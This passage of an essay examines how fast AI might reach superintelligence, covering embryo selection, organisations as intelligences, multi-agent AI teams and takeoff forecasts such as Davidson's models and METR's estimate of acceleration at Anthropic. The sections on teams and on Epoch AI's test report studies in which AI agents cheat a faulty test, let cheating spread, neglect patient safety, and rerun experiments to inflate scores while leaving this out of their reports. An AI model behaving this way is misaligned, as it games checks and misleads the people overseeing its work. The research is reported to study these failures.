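The expected gain is the average score of the best of *n* embryos, in standard deviations, times the spread of predicted scores among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the predictor explains a share *R²* of the variance in IQ, its predictions have a spread of 15 × √*R²* across the population. Full siblings vary about half as much genetically as the population does, measured as variance, so the formula is:

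gain = *zₙ* × 15 × √(*R²* / 2)

The highest-scoring of ten embryos is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above their average (*zₙ* = 1.54). If the predictor explains 10 per cent of the variance in IQ, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings is 15 × √0.05, or 3.35 points, so selecting that embryo gains about 5 points over the average sibling.

| Share of IQ variance explained | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
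|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The bottom row corresponds to the estimates in Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, which requires a predictor that captures nearly all the genetic effects that add together. Their estimated gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos is therefore for a mature technology. Companies have claimed about half as much. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that an American firm, Heliospect Genomics, was telling prospective customers that choosing among ten embryos would bring more than six points. By the formula, a gain of that size requires a predictor that explains at least 13.5 per cent of the variance.

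Critics doubt that couples would get the full amount. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the technology of the time would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. In the large families they studied, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest, so a couple could not count on getting the average gain.

Several corrections lower the 5-point estimate. A predictor built from data on unrelated people picks up some effects of upbringing, because parents provide both genes and a home. Siblings share those effects, so the predictor is weaker at telling them apart. Some embryos also never become a baby, which leaves fewer to choose from. If the predictor is a quarter weaker between siblings and only five of the ten embryos are viable, the expected gain falls from 5.2 points to 2.9. Predictors also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from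 that of the people in the original data, who were mostly European.

A gain of a few IQ points could still matter across a whole population. If everyone gained 5 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about one in 740 to one in 260. But most couples conceive without fertility treatment, and few of those who have it will produce ten embryos or pay to have them tested.

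### Brain implants

An implant could help an adult at once, but in 2026 implants were still experimental treatments for people who had lost the ability to move or speak. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 people in its trials by January. Participants can move a cursor or play a game by thinking about the movement. In one of the best results for speech, a Stanford team reported in 2023 that a woman with a paralysing disease could produce 62 words a minute through implanted electrodes, compared with about 160 in normal speech.

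This is a great improvement for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person would gain nothing from a channel slower than their voice. Even a much faster channel would only speed up communication with the computer. Bostrom's doubt about implants still applies, since the woman's electrodes read the words she was trying to say but didn't help her think of them.

### Twenty years to grow up

A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would be born in about September 2027 and turn 20 in 2047. That is also the median date for high-level machine intelligence in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which predates the mathematics results of 2026. If the child earned a doctorate, they would start work as a researcher in the early or mid-2050s. Byrnes expects language models to stall and a more powerful method to arrive between 2030 and 2050. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligent AI researchers might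 exist within a year if trends continue. On all of these forecasts, embryo selection comes too late to affect who builds the first human-level AI.

AI tools have changed much faster than embryo selection can take effect. Programmers who returned for a second METR study had lost time using AI in the first, but probably saved time about a year later. People can also use a new model as soon as its developer releases it. Embryo selection could have a substantial effect before human-level AI only if AI progress stopped, or governments agreed to hold it back, for decades. The selected children would then have time to become researchers, and better genetic predictors would make the next generation's gains larger.

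## What organisations add, and where they stop

A company can hire a cleverer employee now instead of waiting twenty years for one, and it can also buy more computers. Sebastian Benthall (2012), in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, concluded that self-improving superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of organisations.

### Corporations as superintelligences

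Benthall defined an organisation as a group of people coordinated in some way, together with the computers and software they use. Economists already describe such groups as having preferences, and many are very good at getting what they want. They also hire analysts, raise money, buy computing power and pay for AI research, which improves their ability to think. Benthall wrote that anyone who feared that a superhuman machine might enhance itself and pursue goals hostile to humanity should, by the same reasoning, also worry about any organisation whose motives are sufficiently unlike a person's.

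His post quotes two objections from Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute that studied the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser would call something superhuman only if it was at least as good as people at just about every skill they use to achieve their goals, from proving theorems to composing music. Some organisations are better than people at digging oil wells, but one that also outdid the best composers would be unusual. He added that organisations inherit the limits of their members, who are not especially rational and whose brain size is limited by their skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse.

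Benthall replied that only the skills an organisation needs for its own goals should count, and that many organisations have warehouses of computers too. The first reply makes the standard too easy to meet. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, notes that a company can be superintelligent at designing rockets, but a calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic in the same sense. The second reply has become more persuasive since 2012. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so by Benthall's definition they are intelligent organisations that improve themselves. But much of that improvement comes from the machines, so it is weak evidence that organising people leads to superintelligence. Miles avoids this problem by considering only corporations that use no AI.

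One reader of the post objected that organisations suffer severe diminishing returns as they grow. Another answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Someone pointed out in a further comment that diminishing returns are compatible with rapid growth, because by some measures humanity has had them throughout the centuries in which it achieved most. Still, adding people helps a great deal with some kinds of thinking and hardly at all with others.

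### Averaging and shared mistakes

Estimating a number suits a group well. Imagine that *n* doctors each guess how many beds their hospital will need next winter, and the hospital uses the average. Each guess has variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two doctors' errors. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, divided by *n*²:

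variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

The typical error of the doctors' average guess is the square root of its mean squared error. Averaging 100 independent guesses reduces the typical error to a tenth of one doctor's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the doctors all read the same report, about 71 per cent of one doctor's error remains.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.5 |
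|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 44% | 74% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 32% | 71% |

In the last column, going from ten judges to a thousand achieves almost nothing. The hospital would do better to find one person with different information. The formula also assumes that the doctors are right on average. If they all tend to guess too low, adding more doctors won't correct the error.

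Copies of one AI model are likely to make similar judgements, like doctors who have read the same report. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) uses the term "pseudo-diversity" for cases where several agents appear to deliberate but add no independent judgement. In Liu's simulations of agents debating in ordinary text, the most efficient number of agents was one at every level of correlation tested. More structured ways of sharing information supported teams of five to ten. These simulations illustrate the argument more than they test it, since Liu built the overhead of passing work between agents into the model. Liu also ran real language models on small tasks such as software repair and legal review. A single agent scored 92 for quality and a team with a shared memory scored 94, but each had only 12 runs, so the difference means little.

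### Why more people don't think faster or better

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for a team of five and 1,225 for a team of fifty. Having many pairs makes trade between AI agents attractive, but it burdens people who have to keep each other informed. If every pair needs ten minutes a week, each member of the team of fifty spends about eight hours a week on it. In a team of 241, it would fill each member's 40-hour week.

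Companies avoid this with hierarchies. Ten thousand employees need only 9,999 links if everyone except the head has one boss. But news from the factory floor reaches the head through several managers, each of whom shortens it. Genewein and colleagues point out that human organisations need deep hierarchies because people communicate slowly, and that an AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee.

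Adding people increases how much work an organisation completes, but it does much less to shorten the time each piece of work takes. An insurance company might settle 10,000 claims a day and still need three weeks for each. Some steps also have to wait for others. If a tenth of a ten-year project has to happen in sequence, the project will take at least a year however many people join. Miles thinks corporations are controllable in large part because they are slow enough that even governments can sometimes react in time.

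The quality of a group's best idea also rises slowly with the number of ideas. As with choosing embryos, going from ten ideas to 1,000 only about doubles the best one's lead over a typical idea, and this assumes that the ideas are independent and that somebody can tell which is best. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a mistake to a professional commentator, but it helped win the game. A committee of professionals would probably have rejected it.

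Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it would have found its strongest player and played little better than that person. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet, though he was apparently reading their discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence. Large groups do better at designing an airliner because engineers can divide it into parts and test each one. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design. If he is right, a company could keep up with an AI that is good at engineering by hiring enough engineers, but hiring more strategists would not protect it from an AI that is better at strategy.

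### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that groups have one too. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. In the first of their two studies, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the differences in performance between groups. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions and took turns to speak.

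Later research is divided. In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They found strong support for the factor, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted the factor better than its members' skill did. In a more cautious meta-analysis the same year, Luke Rowe and colleagues found that the factor had a correlation of 0.26 with groups' performance on other tasks, which means it explained about 7 per cent of the differences. They also found that most of the studies were too small to be reliable.

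Critics doubt that the factor exists or that it is separate from individual ability. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data in 2017 and found little support for a general factor. In three studies with 312 people, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that individual IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups and that turn-taking had no effect.

Even the favourable results come from small groups that met briefly. They suggest that better discussion can improve a committee, as Vinge hoped software would, but they don't show that a group can become superhuman through good enough discussion, or that a corporation of 50,000 people has any such factor.

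### Dozens of agents and one proof

Organisations made partly of AI agents can avoid some of these limits. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. A team of mathematicians had begun the same task in 2024 and expected it to take years. Dozens of copies of Claude completed the proof in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean code and using 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, supervised them, occasionally telling them which part to do next.

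Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Peng's team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which. An agent could use the map to choose its next task, and could search descriptions of earlier results to find ones to reuse. It did not need to ask dozens of other agents what they were doing, so the number of pairs of agents in the team hardly mattered.

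Lean removed the other main difficulty, judging the results. The agents probably shared many misconceptions, but the checker would reject a false proof however many of them agreed on it. Mathematicians had also supplied the overall plan, a published simplification of Wiles's argument. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to do the same work by hand, said that the result demonstrates what such methods can now do but that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

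Two months later, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the time as 30 hours, which is almost nine times as fast as the first team. If the first team had 50 agents, the second had twenty times as many and used more than twice as much agent time. This looks like diminishing returns, but the model and the tools had also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding agents.

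Few projects come with a clear plan and a perfect way to judge the results. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when each treats the others as tools, with well-defined requests and answers, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

### Teams that are less careful than their members

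AI teams can also be more effective than a single agent but behave worse. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted higher profits. The researchers based these ten tasks on real cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goal better than a single copy of the model, but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely.

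The difference was 2.92 points on an ethics scale from 1 to 7, partly because single agents refused the work more often. When some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. With all refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points, so the teams' proposals were also less ethical.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, AI agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget would pay to treat only 14. The agents had to choose between missing patients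 and overspending.

One version of the task went to a single agent, and another to a manager agent that divided it among eight programmer agents. All the agents in a run used the same model, and the researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

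The researchers attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each group member to leave a problem to someone else. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. Agents that noticed were less likely to fix the fault if it lay outside their own part. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap.

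In a second task, agents built a system to recommend news articles, half of which were misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, but Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The three behaviours explained the gap less well here, consistently accounting for part of it for only one model. A developer can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that is safe on one task will be safe on another.

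Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with the authority to change anyone's code. Human organisations commonly do both, which suggests that some of what people have learned about managing each other carries over to AI.

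### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied another way a team can be worse than its members. Its 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, used programming problems that included a faulty test, which only code forbidden by the instructions could pass. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code and fail the test.

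Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Teammates influenced the agents after that round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

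This could be a serious problem for large teams. If each of ten agents has a 7 per cent chance of cheating, there is a 52 per cent chance that at least one will. If an automatic check accepts the cheat and the others see it, nearly all of them may follow. Mistakes that were almost independent then become highly correlated, so a bigger team gives little protection.

Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them cheated too. An agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings worked better. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Three rounds after cheating first spread, 30 per cent of agents were cheating if the honest ones stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent if they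 posted warnings.

The spread of cheating had limits. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

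### The organisation as a standard for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind count a system as AGI if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower standard than replacing a skilled bookkeeper. They define superintelligence by comparison with organisations. A superintelligence has to do better on virtually any task than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on it with 2010 technology, and it should be at least ten times as fast.

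They chose such a high standard partly to avoid deciding whether a superintelligence is an individual or a group, since one system might run as millions of copies. Limiting the experts to 2010 tools prevents them from building a superintelligence and handing it the task, which would make it impossible for any AI to surpass them. The limit also provides the useful comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor thought was missing.

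This definition puts AGI and superintelligence much further apart than Good's account did, because Good compared the machine with individual people. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years do 300,000 person-years of work. To do that work in one year, an AI system would need to match 30,000 experts who each work ten times as fast as a person. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that matched human experts in every field would still fall between AGI and superintelligence. Such a system could replace every accountant, lawyer and engineer without meeting their definition of superintelligence.

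The Fermat proof shows how demanding the standard is. Thirty thousand experts would each have needed to write only 43 lines a year to produce as much in a decade, so the agents' achievement was mainly their speed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better candidate, because nobody knows whether a whole profession working on nothing else for ten years would have found it. But these are two tasks in one field, and a mathematician helped with the Riemann proof.

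Once AGI exists, its owners might cross part of the gap just by running more copies. That should work for tasks that agents can divide up and check, such as computer-checked proofs, but much less well for tasks that depend on one very good idea, because 30,000 copies of a median thinker are a poor substitute for a brilliant one. Genewein and colleagues say it is still unclear how much a group of similar language models can gain from working together, and that today's AI teams often benefit from dividing the work rather than from real specialisation. AI agents can share experience far more fully than people can, which makes them easier to coordinate but also more likely to make the same mistakes.

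## What existing systems do to the speed of takeoff

Whoever builds AGI will probably use it for AI research, so the time from AGI to superintelligence depends on how fast that research can go. Earlier tools shorten that time in one way and lengthen it in another.

Existing systems raise the baseline against which AGI's speedup is measured. Suppose AGI lets a laboratory do research ten times as fast as unaided people could. If the researchers had no useful tools before, their work suddenly goes ten times as fast, but if tools had already tripled their speed, AGI multiplies it by only 10/3, or about 3.3.

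In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) gets the same ratio from a simple model of research. An agent tests one hypothesis at a time, and a share *r* of the hypotheses are useful. With probability *β*, which represents its intelligence, the agent picks a useful one directly. Otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of success at each step is therefore *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. When useful hypotheses are very rare, a perfect agent (*β* = 1) is about ten times as likely to succeed at each step as one with *β* = 0.1. If tools raise the weaker agent's *β* to 0.3, the ratio falls to about 3.3.

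Earlier tools also bring AGI sooner, and some will still be useful once it arrives. Suppose AGI would take 12 years of unaided research, and superintelligence another 20.

| Situation | AGI arrives | Research speed before and after | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Year 12 | 1, then 10 | Year 14 |
| Tools that AGI makes redundant | Year 4 | 3, then 10 | Year 6 |
| Tools that help AGI as much as they helped people | Year 4 | 3, then 30 | Year 4.7 |

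In the second row, the tools make the step smaller, but takeoff still lasts two years and begins eight years sooner. In the third, it lasts eight months. Which effect dominates therefore depends largely on whether AGI replaces the tools or uses them. A coding assistant would be little help to a system that writes better code itself, but AGI would still benefit from faster chips, automated tests and a searchable record of past experiments. The outcome also depends on how many of the easy improvements people have already made with the tools, because AGI would have to start on the harder ones that remain.

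### Effort, difficulty and bottlenecks

These effects fit the formula that Byrnes borrows from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort applied to improving a system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. If a laboratory doubles its effort while each improvement becomes twice as hard, progress continues at the same rate. Tools increase the effort before AGI arrives, but they also raise the difficulty if they use up the easy ideas. Bostrom thought takeoff could become very fast once the AI supplied most of the effort, because each improvement would add to the effort behind the next.

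This relation organises the argument but predicts little by itself. Forecasters can measure recalcitrance only by seeing how much progress a given effort brings, so they can explain almost any result afterwards by adjusting their estimate of it.

The bottleneck rule gives firmer limits. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job speeds up by:

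1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work automated | AI ten times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Even if AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly, the whole would go only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. People often treat this limit as a reason to expect slow progress, and for partly automated research it is a good one. But it also means that steady automation need not bring steady acceleration. With very fast AI, automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten. A laboratory could automate a little more each year, see modest gains for a long time, and then speed up enormously as it automates the last human tasks.

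### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) combined effort, difficulty and bottlenecks in one economic model. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the model ranks AI systems by effective compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. The largest systems of 2022 used about 10²⁴ operations, and Davidson's median estimate for human-level AI was 10³⁵. He thought AI that could do every human job would most likely need about ten thousand times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, but his range ran from ten times to a billion times.

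Two feedback loops speed up progress across that gap. Impressive AI attracts investors, who pay for larger training runs. AI also does part of the work of designing chips and software, so the next system arrives sooner and does more of that work.

The model represents bottlenecks with a parameter, ρ, which sets how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. Davidson used −0.5, which he took from similar economic cases. In a simple version of the formula, the maximum gain from automating a share *p* of the work is (1 − *p*) raised to the power 1/ρ. For 90 per cent automation, this gives the tenfold limit at ρ = −1 but a hundredfold limit at −0.5. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is therefore about ρ, which economists estimated from industries where machines replaced only some of the workers.

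This gave Davidson his estimate of about three years to go from 20 per cent of jobs to all of them, and another one to 12 months to reach superintelligence. The second stage is short because training a model takes far more computing than running it. In one of his examples, a laboratory that has just trained an AGI can use a tenth of its computers to run 100 million copies as researchers. He assumed that doubling the quality of AI software would by then take four million researcher-years, a hundred times as much as today. Split equally among the copies, that is about two weeks' work, and Davidson allowed about a month.

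The example assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without waiting for each other or for experiments. Davidson's full model includes a penalty for working in parallel, and a severe enough penalty removes the explosion. The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, and he ran it many times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The date of AGI changed easily, but most changes left the sharp acceleration in place. A set of conservative assumptions removed it, so the model doesn't prove that an explosion has to happen.

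One of its loops started much sooner than he expected. He guessed that investors would "wake up" to AI in about 2034. According to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), by November 2026 the American data-centre boom was already set to be one of the largest peacetime investment expansions in the country's history. The three-year estimate is harder to check because the 20 per cent refers to jobs AI could do once companies had adapted it, not jobs it has taken over.

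### The models that followed

In 2025 Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, focused on a laboratory that has fully automated its research but gets no more chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. Suppose software first doubles in quality in 12 months, and each doubling lets the laboratory do twice as much research per month. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes just under seven, and the whole series of doublings would fit into four years. If each needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

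Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) gave about a 60 per cent chance that such a loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, gives a month-by-month story. The table shows how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress at the story's fictional leading company.

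| Date in the scenario | What AI contributes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Coding assistance | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Nearly expert research engineering | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coding | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Superhuman AI research | 50 times |

In the scenario, bottlenecks limit how much AI speeds up research. In March 2027 the company has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed. They make overall progress only four times as fast, because coding is only part of the research. The speedup rises to 50 times when AI also becomes better than people at choosing experiments. As with the bottleneck rule, most of the acceleration comes only when AI can do the last human tasks.

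The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, now updates its forecasts with a mathematical model. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters first estimated the date from the length of the tasks AI can complete, but by August they preferred to use how much AI speeds up programmers, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains. They assume that the extra speed, which is 1 if programmers work twice as fast, keeps doubling at a steady pace. Programmers who were twice as fast would then become three, five and nine times as fast over the next three doublings. The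 forecast therefore depends on programmers' estimates of their own speed, which were badly wrong in METR's first trial.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation, between August and October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team studied internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration.

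The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results from public models alone could mean that one model jumped ahead while the underlying pace stayed the same. The clearer acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the case. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

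Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in how fast researchers work, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

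Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling the rate of progress without more computing requires nine times as much research work. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, she thinks the figure may now be about ten, which would mean each researcher doing ten days' work each day.

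Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits her estimate surprisingly well. This is weak confirmation, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and substantially different assumptions about bottlenecks would change her answer. But her calculation shows how a very large increase in working speed can produce only a modest increase in the pace of progress. If the remaining bottlenecks disappeared, the pace could rise much further without the researchers working any faster.

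### How forecasters responded

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's findings that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

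Their methods give somewhat different dates. The full model, restricted to runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, has a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match an estimate of 1.2 for the previous May makes the median later, because the speed-up between those two dates is then growing more slowly than in most of the original runs. A simpler projection of recent progress gives July or September, and others give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these estimates rely on the same company's figures, so they don't independently confirm each other.

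By other measures, reality is still behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75 per cent in July. At that pace, the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026 would have covered about 14 months of the scenario. Reality would then be roughly five months behind on those measures and five months ahead on research speed. Both could be true if AI is unusually useful to the people who build it, but the research-speed figure comes from one company and rests partly on secret evidence.

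In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration depends on a loop in which better AI provides more research labour, the extra labour produces more useful research despite limited computing, and that research makes AI better.

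He thinks recent events are strong evidence for the first stage. He also thinks they rule out the strictest bottleneck views on the second, because progress sped up after labour did, even though growth in computing did not accelerate. Experiments could still become the limit later, and some algorithms may work only in larger training runs, in which case extra researchers would have to wait for more chips. He changed his view of the third stage only slightly, since some recent progress may have come from methods that were easier to improve. He concludes that progress may or may not accelerate further, and a later version adds that his conclusions apply "if we take the METR report at face value". Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

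If METR is right, Anthropic has reached Christiano's milestone of doubled research speed or soon will. The next doublings might come as quickly as in his illustration, where people had about a year to adapt, or more slowly, as in Davidson's weaker case. Their pace depends on the bottlenecks, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of those.

### What public models can and cannot do

Evidence about public models is easier to check. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated it with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported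 that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's measurements to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the estimates of how long people take were consistently wrong by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours might really be about four hours or 23. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

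Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink any assumption of slow progress once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow from five hours to a 40-hour working week in a year and to two working weeks four months later, though the models would still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

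Models do worse on tasks where success is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction needs this kind of judgement. If people still have to supply it, it could be the tenth of the work that limits the gain to tenfold.

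Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the human method.

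Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. Owen and Bye corrected for this and put the figure at 15 per cent, and the gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though they had noted that this would inflate the results. Sol's report did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

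Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The models struggled to carry out an idea they already knew, so coming up with ideas is not the only difficulty.

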